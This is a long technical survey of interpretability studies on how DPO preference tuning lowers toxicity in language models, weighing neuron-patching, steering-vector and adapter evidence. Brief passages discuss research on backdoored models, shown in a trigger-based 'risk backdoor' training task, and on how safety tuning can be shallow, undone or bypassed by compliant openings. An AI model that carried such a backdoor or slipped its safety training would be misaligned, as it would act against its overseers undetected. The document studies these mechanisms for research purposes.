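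On GPT-2, the patch lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465. DPO had lowered it to 0.210, so the patch reproduced 0.080 of DPO's 0.335 reduction, or 23.9%. It reproduced 16.5% of the reduction on Mistral, 3.1% on Llama and 2.5% on Gemma. The researchers also tried a stricter definition, which counts only neurons whose value vectors visibly promote toxic words. There were 59 of these in GPT-2 and between 3 and 14 in each of the other models. Patching them reproduced 19.7% of the reduction on GPT-2 and less than 2% on the others; on Gemma, the average score changed by only 0.001. The explanation did best on GPT-2, the model for which Lee and colleagues had devised it.

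The patch tests only part of what Lee and colleagues described. It suppresses the toxic neurons but leaves out the offset that had suppressed them. The offset also reaches the output, where it may lower toxicity directly. Lee and colleagues had therefore already found small changes spread over many neurons, but they wrongly supposed that these changes matter mainly through their effect on a few toxic neurons.

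Earlier versions of the second study report quite different figures. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) attributes 31.8% of the reduction to dampened toxic neurons, while *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) attributes only 4.9%. The researchers calculated both figures by measuring how far each neuron's output points along the probe before and after DPO, then adding up the changes. These are not recovery scores, because they measure how much the neurons' output in the toxic direction falls, not how much less toxic the text becomes.

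The two methods can give different results for the same neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used both on GPT-2 Medium in *Beyond Toxic Neurons*. Projection attributed 4.9% of the reduction to the toxic neurons whose positive activations DPO had dampened. Of the 128 toxic neurons, 36 had positive activations before DPO, and patching those 36 lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.409, which is 18% of DPO's reduction. One reason for the difference is that patching includes knock-on effects. Lowering a neuron's activation in layer 12 changes the input to all later layers, while projection counts only the neuron's own output.

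The denominators also differ. The projection method divides by the total reduction from neurons that lowered toxicity and ignores the neurons that raised it. If the first set lowers the projection by 10 and the second raises it by 6, the net reduction is 4. A group of neurons that lowers the projection by 0.5 then accounts for 5% of the first set's reduction but 12.5% of the net reduction.

The 31.8% and 4.9% figures both come from projection, so the choice between projecting and patching can't explain why the first is more than six times the second. The most likely reason is a difference in how toxic neurons are defined, since a looser cut-off includes more neurons and therefore a larger share of the change. The percentage of DPO's effect explained by toxic neurons means little unless the model, the neurons and the measure are specified.

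### Four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues then looked for the rest of the effect. For every neuron they computed how much less it writes in the toxic direction after DPO:

$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{pre}} v_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}} v_i^{\text{dpo}}\right)\cdot \hat{w}.$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, and the activations $m_i$ are averages over the prompts. A positive $\Delta_i$ means the neuron contributes less toxicity after DPO than before. In each model, between 52% and 58% of the neurons had a positive $\Delta_i$, and the rest contributed more toxicity than before. These two large sets of changes mostly cancel, and DPO's net effect is the difference between them.

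The researchers kept only the neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$ and grouped them by the direction of the value vector and the sign of the activation before DPO.

| Group | Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Activation after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | towards toxicity | positive | lower |
| TN | towards toxicity | negative | lower, so further below zero |
| AP | away from toxicity | positive | higher |
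| AN | away from toxicity | negative | higher, so closer to zero |

Some of the vectors that point away from toxicity promote swear words when their signs are reversed. In GPT-2, nine tenths of the selected neurons are in the two groups with negative activations, because 87% of all its neurons have a negative average activation. In the three larger models, each group contains between a fifth and a third of the selected neurons.

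Yang and colleagues patched the groups into the base model, adding one group at a time. The table gives the recovery, calculated from the published toxicity scores, for these patches and the study's other edits.

| Edit to the base model | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 toxic neurons | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| TP | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| TP and AN | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
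| TP, AN and TN | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| All four groups | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |
| Neurons that raise toxicity | −92% | −16% | −81% | −33% |
| Probe steering | 70% | 63% | 94% | 50% |
| Editing rule, β = 0.55 | 102% | 100% | 112% | 121% |

The groups interact, so the change from one row to the next doesn't measure a group's own importance. When Yang and colleagues patched single groups in the earlier tests on GPT-2, TP alone recovered 48% and AN alone 18%, but patching both together recovered 87%.

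All four groups together come close to DPO or go past it, which looks like strong support for the explanation. However, part of this success is built in. Value vectors barely change during DPO, so $\Delta_i$ is approximately

$$\left(m_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}}\right)\left(v_i \cdot \hat{w}\right).$$

This product is positive only when the activation falls in a neuron that points towards toxicity, or rises in one that points away from it. The pattern in the last column of the first table therefore follows from how the researchers selected the neurons, and would appear even if DPO had shifted every activation at random. The four groups cover every combination of direction and sign, so together they include every selected neuron. Patching all four means patching every neuron whose activation DPO shifted in the direction that reduces toxicity.

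DPO's shifts are close to random by the researchers' measure. Across all neurons, the correlation between a neuron's activation shift and its alignment with the probe was between 0.001 and 0.004. A tendency this weak can still add up to a net reduction in toxicity over hundreds of thousands of neurons, but it doesn't fit the idea that DPO adjusts each neuron according to the direction of its value vector.

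Measured toxicity depends on what the patched model writes, so the patch did not guarantee that it would fall. As a control, Yang and colleagues patched the other half of the neurons, those with a negative $\Delta_i$, to their post-DPO averages. Toxicity rose in every model, from 0.545 to 0.853 on GPT-2 and from 0.496 to 0.536 on Llama. So disturbing half of the neurons is not enough to make a model less toxic, and the probe predicts which way the text's toxicity will change.

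The same control shows that DPO also made unfavourable changes, which the patch of the four groups leaves out. Yang and colleagues think this is probably why the patch can outperform DPO. Patching all MLP neurons at once would show how much of DPO's effect the average activations account for, but their results don't include this test.

The groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. On GPT-2, the researchers instead tried three directions, roughly corresponding to obscenities, mild insults and sexual terms. They gave up on sorting neurons this way because 74.7% of value vectors pointed towards at least one of the three and away from another. Chance alone would produce almost the same figure, since three coin tosses give a mix of heads and tails 75% of the time. For most neurons, the label "towards toxicity" or "away from toxicity" may reflect little more than the sign of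 a very small number.

### A rule that doesn't need the DPO-trained model

The last edit of Yang and colleagues is their derived one, which needs only the base model and a toxicity direction. Without the trained model they couldn't tell which neurons DPO would move helpfully, so they sorted all neurons into the four groups by the same two signs. The edit has two settings:

- β is the share of neurons to edit in each group. The main version ranks them by cosine similarity with the probe.
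- α is the size of the change, as a fraction of the neuron's activation.

The rule multiplies the activations of the chosen TP and AN neurons by $1-\alpha$, and those of the chosen TN and AP neurons by $1+\alpha$. A neuron contributes $m_i(v_i\cdot\hat{w})$ to the toxic direction. This contribution is positive in the first two groups, so the rule shrinks it, and negative in the other two, so the rule makes it more negative. With α = 0.01, a contribution of 0.50 becomes 0.495 and a contribution of −0.50 becomes −0.505. Both changes lower the total by 0.005. Over the set $S$ of edited neurons, the direct effect is

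$$-\alpha \sum_{i \in S} \left| m_i\,(v_i \cdot \hat{w}) \right|,$$

which can't be positive as long as each neuron's activation has its usual sign.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B compare the rule with DPO. Log perplexity measures how badly a model predicts Wikipedia text, so lower is better. F1 measures word overlap between the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and the real continuations, so higher is better.

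| Llama-3.1-8B | Toxicity | Log perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.496 | 1.94 | 0.225 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 2.69 | 0.221 |
| All four groups patched | 0.278 | 1.94 | 0.207 |
| Probe steering | 0.335 | 2.72 | 0.187 |
| Rule, α = 0.01, β = 0.55 | 0.241 | 1.96 | 0.196 |
| Rule, α = 0.01, β = 0.6 | 0.183 | 2.11 | 0.193 |
| Rule, α = 0.01, β = 0.8 | 0.045 | 2.19 | 0.186 |

With β = 0.55, the edited model has exactly the same toxicity as the DPO-trained one, a recovery of 100%. The exact match is less impressive than it looks, because adjusting β can produce almost any toxicity between 0.496, with no neurons edited, and 0.045, with 80% edited. Yang and colleagues had a reason to try values near 0.55, since DPO had lowered the toxic contribution of about half the neurons. But that doesn't favour 0.55 over 0.6, and they compared the settings on the same prompts that they used for the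 final scores.

A better test is to compare the other effects of the edit and DPO once toxicity matches. The edit lowered F1 by 0.029, about seven times the 0.004 drop under DPO. In the other three models, F1 was also lower with the rule than with DPO. The edit left perplexity almost unchanged, while DPO roughly doubled it, after converting from log perplexity. An engineer who wants less toxic text might well prefer the edit, but it matches DPO only on toxicity. It lowers F1 too much and changes perplexity too little.

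One result doesn't fit the explanation. According to the formula above, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 should make the direct push against toxicity four or five times as strong, even with β lowered from 0.55 to 0.5. Yet toxicity rose in all four models, from 0.241 to 0.299 on Llama and from 0.125 to 0.264 on Mistral. The formula covers only what the edited neurons write, not how later layers respond. The edit must therefore work partly through effects that a count of toxic contributions doesn't capture.

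### How far a cruder edit gets

Probe steering is much simpler. It subtracts a multiple of the probe vector from the last layer's residual stream at every token. Because the change comes so late in the network, it can do little more than make toxic words less likely by a similar amount in every context. DPO can't work this way, since it changes activations throughout the model. But steering still recovers 63% of DPO's effect on Llama, (0.496 − 0.335)/0.255, and between 50% and 94% across the four models. On Gemma, steering and patching all four groups both give a toxicity of 0.260.

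These percentages are not upper limits, because Yang and colleagues chose the steering strength to protect language quality. Stronger steering recovered 90% on Llama but raised log perplexity to 3.53. The figure for Mistral is also uncertain, because the paper has two toxicity scores for its DPO-trained version, 0.191 in the main results and 0.221 in the appendix. Using the 0.221 score would raise the recovery from 50% to 55%.

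Lee and colleagues had also subtracted the value vector of a single toxic neuron, which recovered 60% of DPO's effect on GPT-2 and 85% on Llama 2. The later patch of 256 toxic neurons recovered only 24% on GPT-2. The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues chose the strength of the subtraction, while the patch changed each neuron by the same amount as DPO did. A direction can strongly affect toxicity even if little of DPO's effect comes through the neurons that write along it.

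Reproducing a large share of DPO's reduction in toxicity is therefore weak evidence about how DPO works. The toxicity score tends to fall when an edit pushes the residual stream away from toxic words, and a researcher who can adjust the edit's strength has a good chance of getting a large share of DPO's effect. The finer rule has the same problem, even though it is a derived edit, because its signs follow from the geometry of the probe and someone could have worked them out without ever seeing a DPO-trained model.

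In a second version of the rule, Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with a direction computed from the model's stored vectors for five obscenities and five friendly words such as "hello" and "thanks". With α = 0.01 and β = 0.6, this version recovered between 92% and 112% of DPO's effect. The only idea it took from the study of DPO was to change very many neurons slightly.

The patching supports that idea better than the rule does. Patching in the toxic neurons' post-DPO activations reproduced so little of DPO's effect that most of it must come from elsewhere. Later work using the pairs from Lee and colleagues also supports the idea. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) trained models until a small classifier could no longer distinguish toxic from harmless continuations by their internal representations.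 Their method made deep changes concentrated in toxicity-encoding neurons, unlike DPO and the other methods they compared. It also lowered GPT-2 Small's toxicity to 0.096, compared with 0.151 for DPO.

So the same preference pairs can produce either a concentrated or a spread-out change, depending on the training method. Lee et al. and Yang et al. both suspect that DPO spreads its changes because it penalises departures from the reference model. That may be part of the reason, but Sepahvand et al. also penalised such departures on harmless text, and their changes were still concentrated.

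The finer rule can reduce toxicity more than DPO because all its small changes push toward lower toxicity. On Llama, about 53 of every 100 neurons moved helpfully under DPO and 47 moved unhelpfully. If every move had the same size, the net effect would be 6 units, while editing 55 neurons in the helpful direction would give 55. DPO isn't designed to minimise this score, and an unhelpful shift in one neuron doesn't matter if others make up for it. With β = 0.8, the rule recovers 177% of DPO's effect on Llama, so it reduces toxicity more than DPO but is a less accurate model of what DPO does.

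The training data may have made edits along the probe look especially effective. Lee and colleagues produced the rejected continuations by pushing GPT-2 along a toxicity probe, so DPO trained the model to avoid the kind of text that this direction produces. Answers that people rejected for many different reasons might not share such a direction. Yang and colleagues expect to find similar groups of neurons in other tasks with two opposite poles, such as biased and unbiased text. Such groups are certain to appear, because any direction sorts the neurons that move against it into the same four groups, but whether patching them would reproduce the fine-tune is an open question.

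## The claim that preference tuning amounts to one steering vector

Yang and colleagues recovered between half and nearly all of DPO's effect on toxicity by subtracting one direction at the last layer, although DPO had changed activations throughout the network. In *D-STEER*, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that preference tuning with DPO works in general by moving a model's hidden states along one fixed direction. If so, adding that vector to the base model's hidden states should reproduce the fine-tune's effect, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's should undo it. They conclude that DPO teaches a model how to behave without changing what it believes.

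### From the loss to a direction

After its last layer, a model has a final vector $h(x)$ for the text $x$ it has read so far. Every token $y$ in the vocabulary has a fixed output embedding $e_y$. The token's logit is the dot product $h(x)\cdot e_y$, and the softmax function turns all the logits into probabilities:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = h(x)\cdot e_y - \log Z(x), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp\big(h(x)\cdot e_{y'}\big).$$

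Suppose that the preferred and rejected answers are single tokens, $w$ and $l$. Both follow the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when one subtracts their log-probabilities:

$$\log \pi(w \mid x) - \log \pi(l \mid x) = h(x)\cdot v, \qquad v = e_w - e_l.$$

For example, let $h = (1, 2)$, $e_w = (3, 1)$ and $e_l = (1, 2)$. Both logits are 5, and $v = (2, -1)$. Adding half of $v$ to $h$ gives $(2, 1.5)$, which raises the logit of $w$ to 7.5 and leaves the logit of $l$ at 5.

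The DPO loss for this pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta[h\cdot v - c])$, where $c$ is the same gap in the reference model. Its gradient with respect to the hidden state is

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta[h\cdot v - c]\big)\,v.$$

The prompt affects the length of this gradient but not its direction, so the loss always falls fastest when $h$ moves along $v$. Raina and colleagues infer that DPO shifts the hidden states of all prompts in roughly the same direction:

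$$h_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx h_{\text{base}}(x) + \alpha v.$$

### What the derivation leaves out

The identity for the log-probability gap is correct, but it holds for every model that produces its probabilities in this way, including one with random weights. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, point out that the cancellation comes from the algebra of the softmax, not from any property of the trained model. The identity therefore can't show that DPO is shallower than other kinds of training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the single answer $w$ also pushes the hidden state in a direction built from output embeddings, towards $e_w$ and away from the average embedding under the model's current predictions.

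The direction also depends on the tokens, so a pair that prefers "Yes" to "No" has a different $v$ from a pair that prefers "Sorry" to "Sure". Raina and colleagues illustrate their claim by computing the gradient at a grid of points around a hidden state. The arrows are all parallel, but the formula guarantees this for any fixed pair, because $v$ doesn't depend on $h$. Elsewhere they recognise that updates from many pairs combine many vectors, and the combination has few dimensions only if the vectors cluster around a few attributes, such as helpfulness. The derivation gives no reason to expect such clusters.

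Jafari and colleagues note that when answers have many tokens, as real ones do, the identity is exact only where the two answers first differ. After that point the preceding text is different for each answer, so the hidden states differ and $Z$ no longer cancels. At each later position in the preferred answer, the loss pulls the hidden state towards the next token's embedding and away from the average prediction. An answer of 200 tokens can therefore contribute nearly 200 directions.

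Finally, training changes weights, and hidden states change only as a result. The simplest possible network, $h(x) = Wx$, shows why this matters. One DPO step on prompt $x$ adds a multiple of $v\,x^\top$ to $W$, which moves the hidden state of another prompt $x'$ by

$$\Delta h(x') = \eta g\,(x\cdot x')\,v,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the positive factor in front of $v$ in the gradient. This is a rank-one update, so the shift varies with the input and can even be zero or reversed.

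In a deep network, the direction can change as well. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) studies how training on one example changes predictions on others. In its formula, a matrix that depends on both prompts transforms the push from one example before it reaches the other prompt's output. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this formula to the first token of an answer.

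### Two prompts with opposite answers

A dataset with two prompts is enough to break the inference from the gradient to a universal shift. The first prompt asks whether Paris is the capital of France, and the preferred answer is "Yes". The second asks whether Paris is the capital of Germany, and the preferred answer is "No". The two directions are

$$v_1 = e_{\text{Yes}} - e_{\text{No}}, \qquad v_2 = e_{\text{No}} - e_{\text{Yes}} = -v_1,$$

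and their average is zero. Now add any constant vector $s$ to the final hidden state. It changes the first prompt's margin by $s\cdot v_1$ and the second's by $-s\cdot v_1$, so whatever it gains on one prompt it loses on the other. With $m = s\cdot v_1$, the average DPO loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m) + \log\sigma(-\beta m)\big],$$

which is smallest at $m = 0$, where it equals its starting value of 0.69. No constant shift of the final hidden state can reduce it.

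A change to the weights can move the hidden states for two prompts in opposite directions. If the network is $h = Wx$ and the prompts are $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$, then adding $v_1(x_1 - x_2)^\top$ to $W$ moves the first hidden state by $v_1$ and the second by $-v_1$. Both answers improve, and repeating the step brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

With less balanced data, the problem would remain but be harder to see. If 70% of the prompts preferred "Yes", the average direction would be $0.4\,v_1$, and adding it would make the answers to the other 30% worse. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related result in language models. Each pair's gradient had the expected effect when the researchers applied it alone, but the combined updates could have a different effect.

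The example doesn't rule out steering at an earlier layer. A vector added halfway through the network might make the later layers rely more on the model's information about capitals, which would favour "Yes" on one prompt and "No" on the other. But the derivation concerns the final hidden state, where no later layers remain to turn a constant vector into different effects. *DSPA*, by Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, avoids the restriction in another way, by making preference steering depend on the prompt.

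Even for a single pair, moving along $v$ can have an unwanted effect. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same direction under the stated simplification that training can set hidden states directly. Suppose the output embeddings are $(-2, 0)$ for "No", $(-3, 1)$ for "Never" and $(2, 0)$ for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" gives $v = (1, -1)$, because the subtraction removes most of the negative meaning that the two answers share. Adding $v$ to the hidden state lowers the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 4, so the gap widens as intended, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 2.

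Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on one prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became much more likely. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers that were usually both refusals. Its refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

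Razin and colleagues' simplification, which treats hidden states as trainable, is still useful. A similarity score derived from it correctly ranked sets of preference pairs by how much DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answers. The simplification can therefore yield good predictions about particular pairs without the separate assumption that all pairs share a single direction.

### The D-STEER experiments

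Since the derivation doesn't establish a common direction, the case for one depends on measurements. Raina and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B with DPO on two public preference datasets, OASST1 and Anthropic's HH, and kept the token embeddings fixed. They then compared the final hidden states of the base and fine-tuned models on the same inputs and averaged the differences:

$$v^\star = \text{average of } \big(h_{\text{DPO}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)\big).$$

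The shifts for individual inputs pointed in nearly the same direction as this average. The paper's text gives cosine similarities in the high 0.9s, while the histogram caption puts the peak between 0.92 and 0.96. When the researchers decomposed all the shifts into perpendicular components, the second largest was typically less than a tenth as strong as the largest.

These values are high for vectors with 4,096 dimensions, and they are evidence of a common component. But at a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96, the part of a shift perpendicular to the common direction still has 28% to 39% of the shift's length, and this part may be the one that matters for behaviour. Suppose DPO moves the hidden state by $(10, 3.5)$ on the Paris–France prompt and by $(10, -3.5)$ on the Paris–Germany prompt, and the embeddings of "Yes" and "No" differ only in the second coordinate. The average shift is $(10,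 0)$, and each shift has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with it. But adding the average to the base model's hidden state would not change the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" on either prompt.

A test of behaviour can rule this out, and Raina and colleagues ran two. In the first, they added multiples of a vector to the base model's final hidden state. Up to a moderate strength, scores from a language-model judge improved and toxicity fell. Beyond that, the answers shared less and less wording with the reference answers. In the second, they subtracted multiples of $v^\star$ from the fine-tuned model's hidden state. Its scores fell steadily and nearly reached the base model's when they subtracted the whole vector. The paper gives the judge's scores, toxicity and word overlap only as plots, so readers can't calculate a recovery with an interval or tell exactly how close the scores came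 to the base model's.

The two tests also use different vectors. The first adds $v = e_w - e_l$, which comes from the embeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens. The second subtracts $v^\star$, which comes from the activations of the two models. The conclusion of the paper then treats them as the same thing. In the terms used for edits earlier, $v$ is derived and $v^\star$ is copied, and their successes mean different things:

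- Adding $v$ must raise the gap between the two tokens that define it, by the squared length of $v$ for each unit of strength. An improvement in how often the model favours the preferred token is therefore partly guaranteed. When a model writes freely, there is also no preferred and rejected token at each step, so the formula doesn't determine which $v$ to add.
- Subtracting $v^\star$ tests whether the average shift matters for behaviour. It doesn't test whether the shift came about in the way the derivation describes.

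A direct test of the derivation would compare $v^\star$ with the average embedding difference over the training pairs. Showing that individual shifts are similar to their own average isn't enough, because they could all point in nearly the same direction without it being the one the derivation predicts.

The final hidden state also comes after everything else the model computes. If all the shifts there were exactly equal, subtracting one vector would restore the base model's predictions no matter how DPO had produced the shifts. Lee and colleagues found a fairly constant offset in GPT-2 that came from small changes to very many neurons. A fine-tune can therefore look like one vector at one point in the network and still be spread across the weights.

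In their spectral analysis, Raina and colleagues state a weaker version of the claim, in which the shift is $\alpha(x)\,v^\star$ and its size depends on the input. This may be closer to the truth, but it is no longer a steering vector, because something in the network has to compute $\alpha(x)$. They also cite earlier findings that safety tuning leaves harmless inputs almost unchanged and sharply redirects unsafe ones. If that is right, an explanation of the fine-tune has to cover how the model distinguishes the two kinds of input, which is harder to explain than the direction.

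*The Value Axis* (2026) provides some evidence against a uniform shift. The researchers used DPO to train models to choose a preferred word, then checked how often that word scored highest along one internal direction. Across ten models, the rate rose from 24.1% to 35.9% when measured in the model's own response, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% in the user's prompt, with 25% expected by chance. A constant vector added at the layer of measurement would change every word's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

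### A peak in the middle layers

Archie Chaudhury's *Alignment is Localized*, from October 2025, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Chaudhury compared Llama-3.2-1B with its Instruct version on 80 pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset. He patched activations from each of the Instruct model's 16 layers (0 to 15) into the base model and measured the change in the log-probability gap between the two answers. The effect was concentrated in the middle layers, with layer 8 the most important, and it grew as he mixed in more of the Instruct model's activations.

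He then used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the effect from how far apart the two models' activations were at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, −0.18, meaning that a greater distance there went with a smaller gain. LASSO tends to keep one variable from a correlated group and drop the rest, and activation distances in neighbouring layers are likely to be strongly correlated. The result is therefore weak evidence that the other layers don't matter.

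The patching is also limited because patches to the residual stream carry everything computed before them. If the patch covers every token position, copying the states after layer 8 is equivalent to running the first nine layers of the Instruct model and then the last seven of the base model, so the relevant changes could be anywhere in those first nine layers.

The same reasoning makes the small effect of patching the late layers puzzling. The states after the last layer contain almost everything the Instruct model has computed, so copying them into the base model should give nearly the same outputs as the Instruct model, and the effect should equal the whole difference between the two models. If the effect is small, either the patch in the middle layers overshoots the Instruct model by a wide margin or the patching missed some of the relevant token positions. The paper's tables don't include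 the unpatched models' scores, which would show which explanation is right.

Copying the base model's states into the Instruct model changed little. Chaudhury takes this as a sign that alignment information flows in one direction. The same experiment is also a reversion test. Reverting a true bottleneck would have had a large effect, so the small effect suggests that the Instruct model can do without the tuned states at that layer because its later layers compensate for the loss.

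The evidence for a small number of directions comes from layer 9, where Chaudhury decomposed the Instruct model's activations and patched in only the four strongest components. The average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full patch. This result is more surprising if the four components explain little of the variance in the activations, but the paper gives two incompatible figures for that share, about 15% in the text and 0.986 in the table. If the table is right, the reduced patch was almost the same as the full one and had to give nearly the same result.

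The components also come from the Instruct model's activations, not from the difference between the two models. The base model may already have had the strongest components of a layer's activations, so four of them can be enough without describing what tuning changed. Patching in the base model's activations, reduced in the same way, would be a control.

Differences in answer length could also produce an effect of 160. If a patch lowered the log-probability of every token by 2, and the rejected answers averaged 80 tokens longer, the gap would grow by 160 without any change in preference. Replacing the activations with random noise had almost no effect, which counts against this explanation, but the log-probability of each answer would be better evidence. Chaudhury also found that activations from the preferred answers raised the gap and activations from the rejected answers lowered it. Part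 of the effect may therefore come from giving the base model information about the answer it is about to score.

Finally, the comparison doesn't isolate preference tuning. The paper describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, but a figure labels the patch as going from DPO to base. An instruction-tuned model has also learned to follow a chat format and to answer questions instead of continuing them, either of which could make a preferred answer more likely. To isolate the preference stage, researchers need to compare the models from immediately before and after it, as in the toxicity experiments.

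### Does a small edit mean shallow alignment?

If someone found a vector that completely reproduced a preference fine-tune, Raina and colleagues would conclude that the alignment is shallow, because so small a change must leave the base model's unwanted abilities in place. Anyone who could remove the change would get those abilities back. They connect this with how easily adversarial prompts defeat alignment training.

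The idea is older than their paper. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small transformers to count letters in a string, nearly always the letter a. They then fine-tuned the models to count the letter b in strings that had exactly one more b than a. A model could do this by counting the a's and adding one. When they removed between 5 and 15 neurons from a model fine-tuned with a low learning rate, it regained its ability to count a's and got worse at counting b's. They call such a small, removable addition a wrapper.

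They found something similar in models that write short children's stories. After one model was fine-tuned to avoid plot twists, 12% of its stories still had them. Thirty steps of training to include twists raised this to 56%. A control model whose original training data had no twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after the same training. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the samples were very small, but the training loss also showed the first model recovering faster than the control.

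Qi and colleagues made a related argument in 2024. They found that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that begins with a few compliant words often goes on to comply.

These results support the view that fine-tuning can leave old abilities in place and be easy to undo, but they don't show that the new behaviour is simple. The size of an edit measures how far the fine-tuned model is from the base model, and the base model may already contain most of what the new behaviour needs. Adding "Answer in French" to a prompt is a tiny change, but the reply draws on much of what the model has learned about French. A vector could likewise switch on complex abilities that the model already has. Consistent with this, Jain and colleagues report that when the original training had taught an ability that properly solved the new task, fine-tuning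 mainly amplified its use.

Ease of removal is no better as a measure of depth, because a small edit can disable a complex ability by breaking one part it depends on. For example, cutting the optic nerve blinds an eye, even though vision is a complex process.

The position of the edit makes some difference. A vector added at layer 8 of 16 can influence seven more layers, while one added after the last layer can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely. So Raina and colleagues' claim about the final hidden state would, if true, be better evidence of shallowness than a peak in the middle layers. Even then, the model's output is fed back as input, so making "Sorry" more likely as the first token can lead the model to write a reasoned refusal that uses the whole network.

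The important questions are which inputs trigger the new behaviour and what the model has to work out to recognise them. Suppose a single vector makes a base model refuse to help with explosives. The edited model might refuse every request containing the word "bomb", including one for a bath bomb recipe, which would mean the vector has attached refusal to a word. Or it might help with the bath bomb and refuse a request for explosives that never names them, which would mean the refusal depends on the base model's understanding of what people are asking for.

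## Rank-one adapters and vectors trained to do the same job

The argument about shallow alignment assumes that someone has found a small edit that reproduces a fine-tune. The most direct way to find one is to train it. Researchers freeze the base model and train only a single vector or a rank-one adapter on the same task as the larger fine-tune. If the behaviour appears, a small solution exists, though the original fine-tune's solution may be a different one.

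For preference data, researchers can use the DPO loss as it stands. The quantity $\Delta(y)$ becomes the amount by which adding a vector $s$ to the hidden state $h$ raises the log-probability of an answer,

$$\Delta_s(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x, h+s) - \log \pi(y \mid x, h),$$

and the optimiser adjusts only $s$. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) uses a two-sided version, in which the vector has to favour the wanted answer when added and the opposite answer when subtracted. Xu and colleagues trained both a vector and a LoRA adapter on Gemma-2-9B-IT with an objective of this kind, and the two scored about the same. They were teaching the model a chosen behaviour, though, not trying to match an existing preference fine-tune. Most studies that compare a fitted edit with a larger fine-tune use other kinds of training.

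A fitted edit can be extremely small and still succeed. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at mathematics by training only 13 numbers with reinforcement learning. Each number scales a fixed, randomly mixed adjustment to the model's weight matrices. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Full fine-tuning reached 55.2%, so the 13 numbers achieved 66% of its gain. Training 196 numbers achieved 87%. Full fine-tuning almost certainly didn't use those random adjustments, so we can infer little from this result about what it did. The result does show that the base model needed very little new information to improve.

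The same constraint limits a model more when it learns from examples than when it learns by reinforcement. On school mathematics problems, training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91% with reinforcement learning, but only to 83% when the model learned from written solutions. Meral and colleagues found a similar contrast in image generators. Their fitted vectors reproduced most of the gains from reinforcement learning, but when supervised training had taught a generator to draw fictional people, the vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the improvement in likeness. An adapter with the same number of parameters recovered more.

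### One direction for scattered facts

Wang and colleagues tested fitted vectors on *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model trained on scattered clues can state the fact they imply, even though that fact doesn't appear explicitly in any training example. They trained Gemma 3 12B on four tasks.

| Task | Training examples | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risky or safe behaviour | Always choosing the risky option, or always the safe one | Describing its own attitude to risk |
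| Risk backdoor | Risky choices when a trigger is in the prompt, safe ones otherwise | Reporting that it has a backdoor |
| Locations | Distances and directions from a codenamed city to real ones | Naming the city and answering questions about it |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a codenamed Python function | Describing the function in words and code |

They trained rank-64 adapters in the MLPs of every layer, then a single one on one MLP matrix in one layer. On the first task, a single adapter at layer 22 did as well as adapters in every layer. On the locations and functions tasks, the adapters in every layer almost completely failed the test, probably because they overfitted to the training examples. A single adapter did much better, at layer 2 for the function $3x+2$ and at layer 15 for Tokyo. So on these two tasks, the larger fine-tune showed almost no out-of-context reasoning for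 a single adapter to reproduce.

The vectors that such an adapter adds lie almost along one line, but their lengths can differ. When Wang and colleagues compared them, they left out the earliest tokens, where the vectors sometimes became much longer. Suppose an adapter has learned to recognise a codename, and adds 10 units of a direction there but only 0.1 units at each of 19 other tokens. A steering vector of the average length, about 0.6, would add far too little at the codename and six times as much as the adapter does everywhere else.

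This may be why the constant vector the researchers extracted from the adapter did worse outside the early layers. They had set its length to the average over 20 tokens, which removed any variation.

The researchers also trained vectors from scratch, which did as well as the adapters or better on the three tasks without a backdoor. However, on locations and functions, they added the vector only at the codename's tokens, whereas the adapter acted on every token and had to learn where to have an effect.

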